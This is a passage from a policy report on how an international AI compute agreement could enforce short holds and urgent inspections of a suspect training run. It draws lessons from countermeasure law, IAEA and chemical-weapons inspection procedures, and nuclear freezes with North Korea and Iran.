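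Article 5.7 does not apply to AI chips, but an AI agreement could copy it. A would have to keep investigating, and its hold would lapse if it stopped. The agreement would have to replace "reasonable period" with a number, because the phrase is too vague for a dispute measured in days. It would also have to require B to provide information, because A can't find out what the warehouse is computing without B's help, whereas a government can study a moth in its own laboratories. If only A had a duty to seek information, B could end the hold by refusing to provide any.

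### What could start within a day

The next table applies each route to the three measures, assuming that the agreement has no special rules on holds.

| Legal route | Chips or cloud access | Inspection | Shipment | Within a day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | A can withdraw services it never promised | A can ask, and B can refuse | A can keep back goods it never promised | Yes |
| Countermeasure | A can withdraw promised services if B is in breach | A can use other measures to press B to agree | A can keep back promised goods if B is in breach | Yes, after calling on B to stop |
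| Treaty suspension | Leaves B's chips running | A can shut out B's inspectors | Ends a duty under the treaty to deliver | Rarely |
| Court order | Can require B to stop | Can require B to give access | Can require a hold or a release | Possible, but usually weeks |
| Security Council | Can require B to stop | Can require B to give access | Can require a hold | Yes, if nobody vetoes it |

A can lawfully take many measures on day five, but nearly all of them affect things that A already controls. The warehouse is on B's soil, and neither retorsion nor a countermeasure gives A's officials a right to enter it. A could still restrict the chips' use if they needed an operating licence that A had a share in issuing. Refusing to renew the licence would be retorsion if A had never promised to renew it. If A had promised, the refusal would be lawful only if B had actually committed a breach.

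A could also disable the chips through a cyber operation. Dias argues that a countermeasure can include disabling the computers used for a breach, provided the operation does not amount to a use of force. But China is among the states that have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace, while the United States has called most of the conditions for countermeasures unclear and unsupported by customary law. If American officials remotely disabled a Chinese data centre, the two governments would probably disagree about the law as well as the facts.

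What State A can do about a suspect shipment depends largely on where it is. In its own port, A can hold a crate under its customs law. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so A would need that state's permission to search it, just as the United States needed China's permission to search the suspect Chinese freighter *Yinhe* in 1993.

### What consent in advance would change

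Most of these difficulties arise because A has to excuse an act that B never accepted. Under Article 20 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. If B had agreed that A could suspend certain chips for seven days on specified evidence, the suspension would be lawful even if the suspicion about the warehouse proved wrong, and B would have no legal ground for countermeasures.

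The limits would also bind A. If A continued a seven-day hold into an eighth day, it would exceed the consent and be in breach, whatever the warehouse contained. An expiry date in a treaty is therefore much stronger than one A announces by itself.

Consent would also make a mistaken hold lawful, so A would no longer owe reparation for it. This would remove a useful deterrent, and the agreement would need a substitute, such as a bond. The agreement could also forbid the parties to retaliate without permission. WTO members, for example, may suspend trade commitments in response to a breach only through the organisation's procedures.

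The parties could consent to a judge as well. The *LaGrand* order shows that judges can act within a day when the question is simple. A small standing panel would have a simpler task than most courts if it only had to decide whether the evidence met the agreed standard, and neither side could veto its decision. The Air Services arbitrators thought that states lose the right to start countermeasures once a tribunal can order interim measures that achieve the same purpose. A fast panel would therefore replace unilateral holds.

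Governments would have to write the consent into their own law. B's promise does not by itself allow an official to lock a private company's data centre, and foreign investors may still have separate rights. Operating permits and cloud contracts would need a clause that allows the hold.

The greatest advantage of consent is that it reduces what A has to prove. Without it, A has to show what 10,000 chips were computing, which could take until the third month. If B had agreed to power down and admit inspectors within 24 hours, a locked gate on day six would be a breach that any government could see. A could then lawfully take countermeasures over the refusal without knowing what was inside. B might still prefer being caught refusing an inspection to being caught training a prohibited model, so the response to a refusal would have to be about as severe for B as the response to a proven violation.

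## Urgent inspection rules and how they have worked

Governments have consented in advance to urgent inspections in two fields. Nearly all have joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, under which any member can demand an international inspection of almost any building on another member's territory. Most have also accepted nuclear inspections, many at 24 hours' notice or less. These rules have existed for decades, so their record gives some idea of what would happen if A demanded entry to the warehouse under a treaty that B had signed.

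### What nuclear inspectors can demand

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments keep nuclear material out of weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 accepts only five states as nuclear powers, and every other member must let the IAEA audit and inspect all its nuclear material. A 35-state Board of Governors oversees this work. It decides by vote, and no member has a veto.

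The inspection agreements follow a model text from 1972, known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that an action by a state is "essential and urgent" for checking that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. It can then call on the state to act without delay, even if the state has already started a formal dispute. Without this rule, a dispute could cause a long delay. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators have another 30 days to choose a third, so two months could pass before the tribunal had all its members.

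Paragraph 18 contains no penalty. If the state still refuses, paragraph 19 lets the Board report the state to the UN Security Council once the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The state must first have every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, but it cannot take this finding to arbitration.

Under this wording, the Board does not have to prove that a bomb exists. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators wanted a realistic standard of proof because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. A refusal to cooperate can also count as non-compliance, but the Board cannot treat every unanswered question as proof of guilt. In Carlson's reading, the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the IAEA must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation.

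Routine inspections cover only agreed places. Paragraph 73 allows the IAEA to make a special inspection when a state's information and explanations are inadequate. But paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult first, and inspectors need the state's agreement to enter additional locations. A disagreement over access goes to arbitration unless the Board decides under paragraph 18 that the matter is urgent.

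The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, allows quicker access. Inspectors can use what the agency calls complementary access, normally at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. When the IAEA has found an inconsistency, it must usually let the state explain before it asks for access, but it can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, and in a typical recent year inspectors have used this access over a hundred times, mostly without publicity.

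### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and so might have much more. American satellite pictures showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold undeclared waste. Samples of the waste might have settled the question, but North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

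On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused. On 25 February the Board, which had seen the satellite pictures, declared access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. It complained about joint American and South Korean military exercises and accused the IAEA of working for the United States.

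Withdrawal from the NPT takes three months, so North Korea would have left on 12 June. On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council, which asked the country on 11 May to reconsider. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency never entered the two North Korean sites they had asked to inspect in 1993. The freeze that the United States and North Korea agreed to in 1994 postponed the inspections. In January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

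The Board took 16 days to turn Blix's request into an urgent demand. That was fast for 35 governments, and it was fast enough because the old waste would stay where it was. The run in the warehouse needs less than twelve days, so at that pace it could finish before the Board made such a demand.

How far the demand caused the withdrawal is harder to judge. North Korea probably had plutonium to hide and might have walked out whatever procedure the Board had used. But the Board's case rested partly on pictures from an enemy's satellites, which made it easy for North Korea to portray the inspectors as spies. The demand also offered North Korea little in return for letting inspectors prove that it had lied. The June talks were the first time in the crisis that it had much to gain by halting its withdrawal.

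A special inspection in Romania the year before had caused no such crisis. The government that had replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu invited the inspectors, who confirmed that his regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The Board reported the case to the Security Council for information only.

### Iran's answers to urgent demands

In 2020, Iran delayed inspections under a 24-hour rule for between seven and eight months. The IAEA had asked in January for complementary access to two places where it suspected old, undeclared nuclear work. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, but it refused, objecting that the questions came from foreign intelligence. In June, the IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed to the visits in late August, after its leaders met the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and inspectors had visited both places by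 the end of September. The samples they took were still useful, because they contained particles of processed uranium.

Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. On 17 November the Board used the language of paragraph 18. It decided by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China against, that it was essential and urgent for Iran to explain the uranium found at three undeclared locations, say where the material was now, hand over documents and allow access for sampling.

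Five days later, the IAEA reported that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain. Iran had previously enriched to that level only at another site. Iranian officials presented the step as a response to the resolution. The demand eventually got some results. In March 2023 Iran promised more cooperation, and by May the IAEA had dropped its questions about one of the three locations.

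The other two were still unresolved in June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance, almost 31 months after calling the matter urgent. Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next morning. The vote probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had prepared long before. But the urgent procedure had done little to reduce the suspicion by then.

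### The 24-day limit

The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers in 2015 tried to prevent endless argument over access by setting deadlines. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared location and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to find a solution. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

The commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough to order access, so the Western members could do so over the objections of the other three. The AI draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, lets either great power block an inspection. However, Iran was in the minority on the commission, and the United States had not agreed to let other members vote to send inspectors to its own sites.

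Critics of the deal argued that 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, warned that Iran could clear out a small workshop before inspectors arrived. The 24-day period also began only when the IAEA formally requested access. Before that, the IAEA asked Iran for an explanation and considered the answer, and this stage had no deadline.

Supporters replied that the ordinary rules put no limit on how long a dispute could last. They also pointed out that uranium is very hard to clean up. For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium there. In 2019, inspectors also found uranium at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, after Iran had removed containers from it.

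The argument is much weaker for work that does not use uranium. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon at the Parchin military base. It asked for access to a building there in 2012 but did not get samples until 2015, after Iran had extensively altered the site. The agency concluded that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to check what had happened there.

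An AI training run is more like Parchin than Kalaye Electric. In 24 days, 10,000 chips can do about 21 times the computation allowed by the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or twice what the run in the warehouse needs. B could also erase the software in minutes and truck away the chips, which would fill about 1,250 ordinary eight-chip servers. Inspectors who arrived on the last day would probably still find the power supply and cooling of a data centre, but little sign of what the chips had computed.

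No access dispute under the Iran nuclear deal is publicly known to have run the full 24 days allowed. The United States left the deal in 2018, so nobody found out whether Iran would have obeyed a vote that went against it.

### A chemical inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable for an unwelcome inspection. Its Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, declared or not. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Director-General starts preparing a team as soon as the paperwork is complete.

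The inspection goes ahead without anyone's approval unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and blocking the inspection takes three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that a member who stays away in effect helps the inspection go ahead, because the threshold counts all members. Tucker's report comes from a workshop where 28 experts worked through an invented case, and they thought a vote to block an inspection extremely unlikely.

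The remaining deadlines are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table applies them to the warehouse, assuming that A makes its request at the end of day five, the team lands 12 hours later, and B uses all the time it is allowed. The table counts hours from the landing.

| Hour | What must have happened | Share of the run complete |
|---|---|---|
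| −12 | B learns which site the inspectors want to see | 43% |
| 12 | B starts recording the vehicles that leave | 52% |
| 24 | B accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one | 56% |
| 36 | B brings the team to the perimeter, and the team takes over exit monitoring | 60% |
| 108 | B lets the team inside | 86% |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless B agrees to extend it | Finished |

Most of the wait is for negotiating the perimeter, the line around the area that inspectors may enter. B can propose a larger area than A requested, which keeps the inspectors further from the buildings they care about and gives B more places to hide things. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. If they cannot, B's perimeter applies, but by hour 108 B must still give inspectors access within the area A originally requested.

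Inspectors can enter most declared chemical plants much sooner, about 27 hours after landing. This is understandable, since the layout of a declared plant is already on file. But the procedure is therefore slowest at undeclared sites, which challenge inspections mainly exist to reach.

While they wait, the inspectors can photograph the exits, check trucks that leave, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They cannot search people or private cars, so a technician could carry a model's weights out on a drive. In one trial inspection, the team arrived during a change of shift and had to let dozens of vehicles go while it concentrated on tankers and large trucks. For the first day or so, B does the recording itself. Tucker reports that the OPCW thought this arrangement had no credibility.

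Exit monitoring must not unreasonably hamper the normal operation of the site. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the run at the warehouse would finish about a day and a half after the inspectors entered.

Once inside, inspectors negotiate with B over how much they may see. B must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it keeps covered is unrelated to the suspicion. Britain's trial inspections suggested that even the most sensitive buildings can allow some form of access if the hosts prepare well, which is encouraging for data centres that hold military or commercial secrets. However, the treaty also lets the hosts log off their computers and switch off displays. In a data centre this could hide everything the inspectors came to see, whereas at a chemical factory it hides a few trade secrets.

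### Why nobody has asked for one

No government requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

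Tucker gives three reasons for this restraint. A request is a political act, it may reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The third reason also applies to AI. If the United States sent inspectors into a Chinese data centre, it would have to expect Chinese inspectors in an American one, and each side might learn more about the other's technology than about any violation.

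The OPCW's habits have probably mattered too. Under the treaty, members should try consultation first whenever possible. When almost a third of the members' first declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, the OPCW offered help with the paperwork. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that the OPCW avoided calling such failures non-compliance so as not to create political animosity. This worked well for governments that were merely disorganised, but it also made challenge inspections seem like a measure reserved for enemies.

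Governments have preferred missions that do not carry the same accusation. OPCW inspectors have gone to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom under improvised arrangements. In March 2026, five European states chose a slower procedure against Russia, asking it for clarification, which it had to provide within ten days. Rampling told the other members in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the five states had concluded that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died of a rare toxin, epibatidine, in a Russian prison in 2024.

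OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) dates the request to 5 March and Russia's response to 13 March. France was still writing to the Council about the matter on 4 May, which shows that a written answer can arrive on time without settling the dispute. Asking for a written answer instead of an inspection still made sense, because inspectors would probably have found little evidence in a prison two years after a death.

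A right to inspect gives a suspicious government an alternative to force, but some governments have used force before inspectors had a chance to work. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a house in Douma, Syria, killing about 43 people (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later without requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW investigators, who were already on their way under a different mandate, reached the site on 21 April. In 2007, Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor without first taking its evidence to the IAEA.

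A procedure that nobody uses may also stop deterring anyone. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led the Syrian government to think it could keep and use chemical weapons at little risk. That is a guess about a secretive regime's motives, but disuse has also had practical effects. In May 2025, 51 members had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country, and 107 had not supplied radio frequencies for the team to use. The organisation has no aircraft of its own, and in the workshop's hypothetical case the available flights could carry only ten of the 30 inspectors at a time. The 12-hour arrival time in the table is therefore very optimistic.

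Regular use would help with both problems. If each side inspected a few of the other's data centres every year without having to give a reason, the teams would stay in practice, and a request would reveal much less about what the requesting government knew.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections until 2005, proposed a way to keep each new case from becoming a dispute over the agency's powers. In papers published from 2007 on, he argued that the Security Council should adopt a general, binding resolution when there was no crisis, so that it settled the consequences of non-compliance before it knew which state would face them. If the IAEA later reported a state for non-compliance and asked for more authority, the Council would grant it at once for that state.

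The extra rights would go beyond the Additional Protocol and include prompt access to people, documents and military sites. They would last until the IAEA could conclude that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state that still failed to cooperate would also have to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Unlike the procedures above, Goldschmidt's plan combines an inspection demand, a hold and a lifting condition.

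Its timing is a weakness, because the extra rights begin only after the Board has found non-compliance, which can take years. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. Harsher consequences might even slow the Board down, since a government willing to vote for a critical report may hesitate if its vote also sets off a binding suspension.

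The plan would not remove the veto either, because the Council would still have to adopt a resolution naming the state, and a permanent member could block it to protect an ally. Governments without nuclear weapons have also long complained that new obligations fall only on them. The five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT accepts as nuclear powers, so they would be writing an emergency rule for everyone else. The two leading states in AI would have the same advantage.

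Even a binding order may not get inspectors access. In December 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment and give the IAEA the access it requested, but Iran continued enriching. The Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's general resolution.

An AI treaty could keep his central idea but require a site to be powered down if inspectors are refused entry. Nobody would first have to find a violation or vote on a named state.

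### Access without agreement on the result

Routine short-notice inspections are fast and fairly calm. The IAEA makes complementary access visits every week, often with a day's notice, and few people outside the agency hear of them. The well-known cases are those in which a government had already refused access, so they make inspections look more contentious than they usually are. But A's demand to enter an undeclared warehouse would be one of the hard cases. In similar nuclear cases, Iran took months to open two sites in 2020, and North Korea never opened the two that the IAEA asked to inspect at Yongbyon.

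Urgent demands from the Board also worsened both disputes in the short run. North Korea announced its withdrawal within 15 days, and Iran stepped up enrichment within five. Neither response led directly to war, and the North Korean crisis led two governments that rarely spoke to negotiate. North Korea and Iran probably had something to hide, so their reactions are weak evidence of how an innocent government would behave.

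In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Investigators later established that these programmes no longer existed. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. They were at work by 27 November, 19 days later, and entered hundreds of sites over the following months. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

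The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. Iraq's record of deception had made its denials hard to believe, and the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons still had open questions and wanted several more months. But the inspectors' quick access did not prevent a war over a false alarm, because the accusing governments had never agreed to accept the inspectors' conclusions. An AI treaty would have to bind A to accept the result of an inspection as firmly as it bound B to allow the inspection.

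## Nuclear freezes agreed while questions stayed open

Several times, governments have agreed to stop nuclear work before inspectors knew what it was for. The suspected government accepts such a freeze, usually in return for something, while the question of guilt stays open. North Korea kept to one for eight years, and Iran has accepted several. The Security Council also ordered Iran to freeze its programme without Iran's consent. The cases differ in what work stopped, who checked that it had stopped, what each side did during the freeze, and how the freeze ended.

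### Eight years at Yongbyon

After the 1993 dispute over special inspections, North Korea kept running a small reactor at Yongbyon. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods in a way that prevented the IAEA from using them to work out the reactor's history. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The US government was considering an attack on the site when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and found the leadership willing to negotiate.

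Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised it 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the idle buildings, and American technicians helped pack the fuel rods into sealed canisters. The crisis had started over how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. That question remained unanswered, and inspectors could not investigate it fully until much of the work on the new reactors was finished.

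The freeze worked for the activities it covered. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two unfinished reactors, which could have produced material for dozens of bombs a year, decayed beyond repair. But the inspectors watched only the plutonium plants, and during those years North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb.

American diplomats confronted North Korea about the uranium in October 2002, and in mid-November the consortium supplying the oil decided to stop. North Korea then broke the seals, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. Within months, North Korea was extracting plutonium from the stored rods.

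The rods were North Korea's equivalent of a checkpoint, since they preserved work done before the freeze that North Korea could still use when the freeze ended. The Agreed Framework had left removing them to a later stage, which was never reached. A long hold on an AI training run would have the same weakness if B kept the checkpoint in its own building.

### What Iran agreed to suspend

Iran's first freeze began with a promise that the two sides understood differently. On 21 October 2003, ten days before an IAEA deadline for full disclosure, Iran told the visiting foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany in Tehran that it would suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing activities "as defined by the IAEA". Enrichment means spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Depending on the definition, the suspension could cover only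 the spinning or also include making the centrifuges and producing the gas.

Iran stopped feeding gas into its centrifuges in November 2003 but kept building more of them. In February 2004 it promised to stop building them too, although some private workshops carried on with existing contracts. In June the IAEA's Board criticised Iran's cooperation, and Iran resumed building centrifuges. It also prepared to turn 37 tonnes of uranium concentrate into gas at a plant in Isfahan, arguing that this was not enrichment.

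The Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004 replaced the general promise with a list of what Iran would stop: making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and running centrifuges, and all work at its conversion plants. Iran kept the Isfahan plant running until the suspension began a week later. It then asked to exempt 20 centrifuges for research, but dropped the request after a few days and let the IAEA put cameras on them.

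The list settled the scope of the suspension but not its legal force. In the agreement, the Europeans recognised that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation, but they also wrote that the talks could not continue without it. Iran regarded the suspension as a favour it could withdraw.

In August 2005 the Europeans offered Iran a package that would have required it to give up making its own nuclear fuel for at least ten years. Iran rejected it and restarted the Isfahan plant on 8 August, though it waited for the IAEA to install cameras before breaking the remaining seals. In January 2006 it broke the seals at Natanz, and within weeks it was enriching uranium again. None of this legally violated the Paris Agreement. The IAEA Board based its September 2005 finding of non-compliance on Iran's earlier concealment.

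Enrichment had stopped for 26 months, but the full list applied for only eight and a half. During that time Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which let inspectors visit workshops and learn much more about the programme's history. But Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told fellow officials that the calm created by the talks had also allowed Iran to complete the Isfahan plant.

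An AI agreement that required B to "suspend training" would be open to the same disputes. B could continue preparing data, running small experiments and installing chips while claiming that none of this was training. If B also described the suspension as voluntary, A would lose the main legal benefit of consent, because B could restart the chips without breaking any promise.

### The Security Council's order

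On 31 July 2006, the Security Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. Acting under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Council required Iran to resume the voluntary suspension it had abandoned. Iran had to stop all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, by the end of August, and the IAEA would verify that it had.

Iran refused, insisting that the NPT gave it a right to enrich. The IAEA reported on 31 August that the work was continuing. The Council then imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. From December 2006, the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment. Iran could have met this condition at any time but never did. It had a single working group of 164 centrifuges in the summer of 2006 and had installed about 19,000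 centrifuges by late 2013.

The order required little more than Iran had already given the Europeans for eight months. In 2004 Iran could present this to its public as a gesture, but in 2006 the same step would have meant obeying the United States and its allies on the point in dispute. That would probably have been hard even for a government with nothing to hide.

In 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, the Council agreed in resolution 2231 to end resolution 1696 and five later resolutions. But it allowed any country in the deal to bring them all back through a procedure known as snapback. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the terms. A country had only to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The old resolutions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them out of force.

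Under this procedure, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because the only resolution they could have vetoed was one that continued its sanctions relief. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the old resolutions returned a month later. Russia and China reject the result, but the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) treats Iran as again bound to suspend enrichment.

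An AI agreement could use snapback to get around an American or Chinese veto. A hold would take effect after a complaint unless the council voted to prevent it. The delay would have to be much shorter than 30 days. The standard of evidence would also need more thought, because under resolution 2231 a government's belief was enough to trigger snapback. Snapback also reinstated the legal order but did not make Iran obey it. Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat such a step as grounds to stop honouring the deal.

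### Exact limits and monthly payments

In the interim deal of 24 November 2013, formally the Joint Plan of Action, Iran and six powers agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program for six months while they negotiated. They had not settled whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium or whether it had once worked on a bomb.

| Activity | Limit from 20 January 2014 |
|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 5% |
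| Uranium already enriched to nearly 20% | Half diluted, half converted to oxide |
| Stock of uranium gas enriched up to 5% | No larger at the end of the six months than at the start |
| Centrifuges | No additional machines, and idle ones stay idle |
| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | No fuel and no major new components |

Iran kept about 10,000 centrifuges running, so it did not have to give up the principle it had defended since 2003. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day. They could check most of the limits by counting machines or weighing material, without judging what Iran intended.

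In return, Iran would receive $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress in diluting the more highly enriched uranium. Western governments suspended a few sanctions, such as those on petrochemicals and car parts, but kept the main ones on oil and banking. Neither side had much to lose by going first, because if Iran had cheated in the third month, the other side could have withheld the remaining instalments, and if the payments had stopped, Iran could have resumed enriching to 20%.

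Iran was suspected of violating the freeze at least once. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5. Iran saw this as permitted research but stopped after the United States complained. The two governments were in constant contact by then, and neither wanted to lose the larger deal over one centrifuge.

The parties repeatedly renewed the arrangement, which lasted almost two years, until the full nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. It is the only one of these freezes that led to the settlement it was meant to make possible. Its design probably helped, but so did a new Iranian president and years of painful sanctions, so the same terms might have failed in 2006.

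For an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent would be a hold that let B keep serving customers on a stated number of chips while the rest stayed off. B would lose less if it were innocent, and inspectors could count the chips in use. But this would only work if the permitted chips were too few, or too poorly connected, to finish the suspected run.

### Cameras that nobody could watch

By early 2021 the nuclear deal was failing without the United States, and Iran's parliament had passed a law to end the extra inspections on 23 February unless sanctions relief arrived first. Besides visiting sites, the IAEA used electronic seals, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If this monitoring stopped, the agency would lose what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what a country has made and where it is. A later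 inspection cannot easily fill a gap in that record, because an inspector who counts 500 centrifuge rotors cannot tell whether Iran made 500 or 700.

Grossi flew to Tehran and reached a compromise two days before the deadline. The equipment would go on recording, but Iran would keep the recordings and withhold them from the IAEA. If the parties revived the nuclear deal, Iran would hand them over and the IAEA could reconstruct the months it had missed. Iran's nuclear agency said it would erase them if sanctions relief did not come. The exact terms were in a confidential annex.

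The sealed recordings benefited both sides. Iran gave away no information in advance and would be no worse off if the negotiations failed. The IAEA might still learn later what it could not see at the time. Unlike an ordinary inspection, a sealed recording is nearly reversible, because it reveals nothing until somebody opens it.

The first understanding lasted three months. Iran and the IAEA extended it by one month in May, and in June it expired without a formal renewal, though most of the equipment kept running. By September the memory cards were filling up. On 12 September 2021 Grossi got permission to service the equipment and replace the cards. The full cards would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and Iran's nuclear agency, so nobody could watch the recordings. The agreement still helped to prevent a confrontation for a while. Western governments then dropped their plans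 for a Board resolution against Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

The worst gap in monitoring was at Karaj, a workshop that made centrifuge parts. An attack in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there and damaged another. Iran then removed all four. It suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras, which the IAEA denied, and refused for months to let the agency replace them. When Iran showed inspectors the remains of the destroyed camera, its memory was missing.

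A new understanding on 15 December 2021 let the IAEA put cameras back at Karaj and replace the memory cards throughout the country. By then the workshop had gone about six months without a recording. Grossi (2022), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, warned that each extension made it harder to restore continuity of knowledge. As the unseen record grew, the agency would have more to reconstruct, and one missing card could spoil more of that work.

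The arrangement collapsed in June 2022, when Iran responded to the Board's criticism by removing 27 cameras and several other instruments. Its talks with the United States had already stalled. The equipment had recorded for about fifteen months, and as far as is publicly known, the IAEA has never seen the recordings. The agency still inspected Iran's declared nuclear material, so it could track the stock of enriched uranium. It mainly lost its count of centrifuges and their parts, which would matter most if Iran wanted to build a secret plant.

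The recordings did not slow Iran down either. In April 2021, two months into the arrangement, it began enriching uranium to 60%.

### Evidence held in trust

Under an AI agreement, B could be asked to keep sealed logs of what its chips do, which foreigners would open only if a dispute arose. Governments worried about secrecy might accept these logs long before they accepted live monitoring. The Iranian case suggests several conditions that an AI agreement would have to improve on.

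Iran, the suspect, held the evidence. The double seals could reveal that someone had opened the storage, but they could not make Iran hand over the evidence. Digital logs are easier to place out of the suspect's reach, because B could send an encrypted copy to a third party abroad every hour. If B and the third party each held half of the key, neither could read the logs alone. Something would still have to prevent B from withholding its half when the logs were needed. B could perhaps deposit that half with a second trustee, but it would then have to trust the two trustees not to collude.

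The release of the recordings depended on a political bargain that covered much more than the recordings could settle. Once the talks stalled, Iran had no reason to release them and the IAEA had no way to demand them. A log would be more useful if its release depended on a narrow event, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or the discovery of evidence that the parties had agreed would justify a hold. If no such event occurred, the trustee would destroy the log after a fixed period to protect B's secrets.

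Someone also has to know at once when a recorder stops. A device can send a signal every few minutes confirming that it is working, without revealing what it has recorded. B's agreement would have to treat a missing signal as a reason for inspection or a hold, because a government hiding a prohibited run would much rather explain a broken recorder than hand over a recording of the run. Iran lost very little by leaving the Karaj workshop unrecorded for half a year after the attack there.

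A perfect log at the warehouse could provide proof on day six instead of in the third month, if releasing it took a day. But it would not stop the chips, and an undeclared site would have no recorder.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

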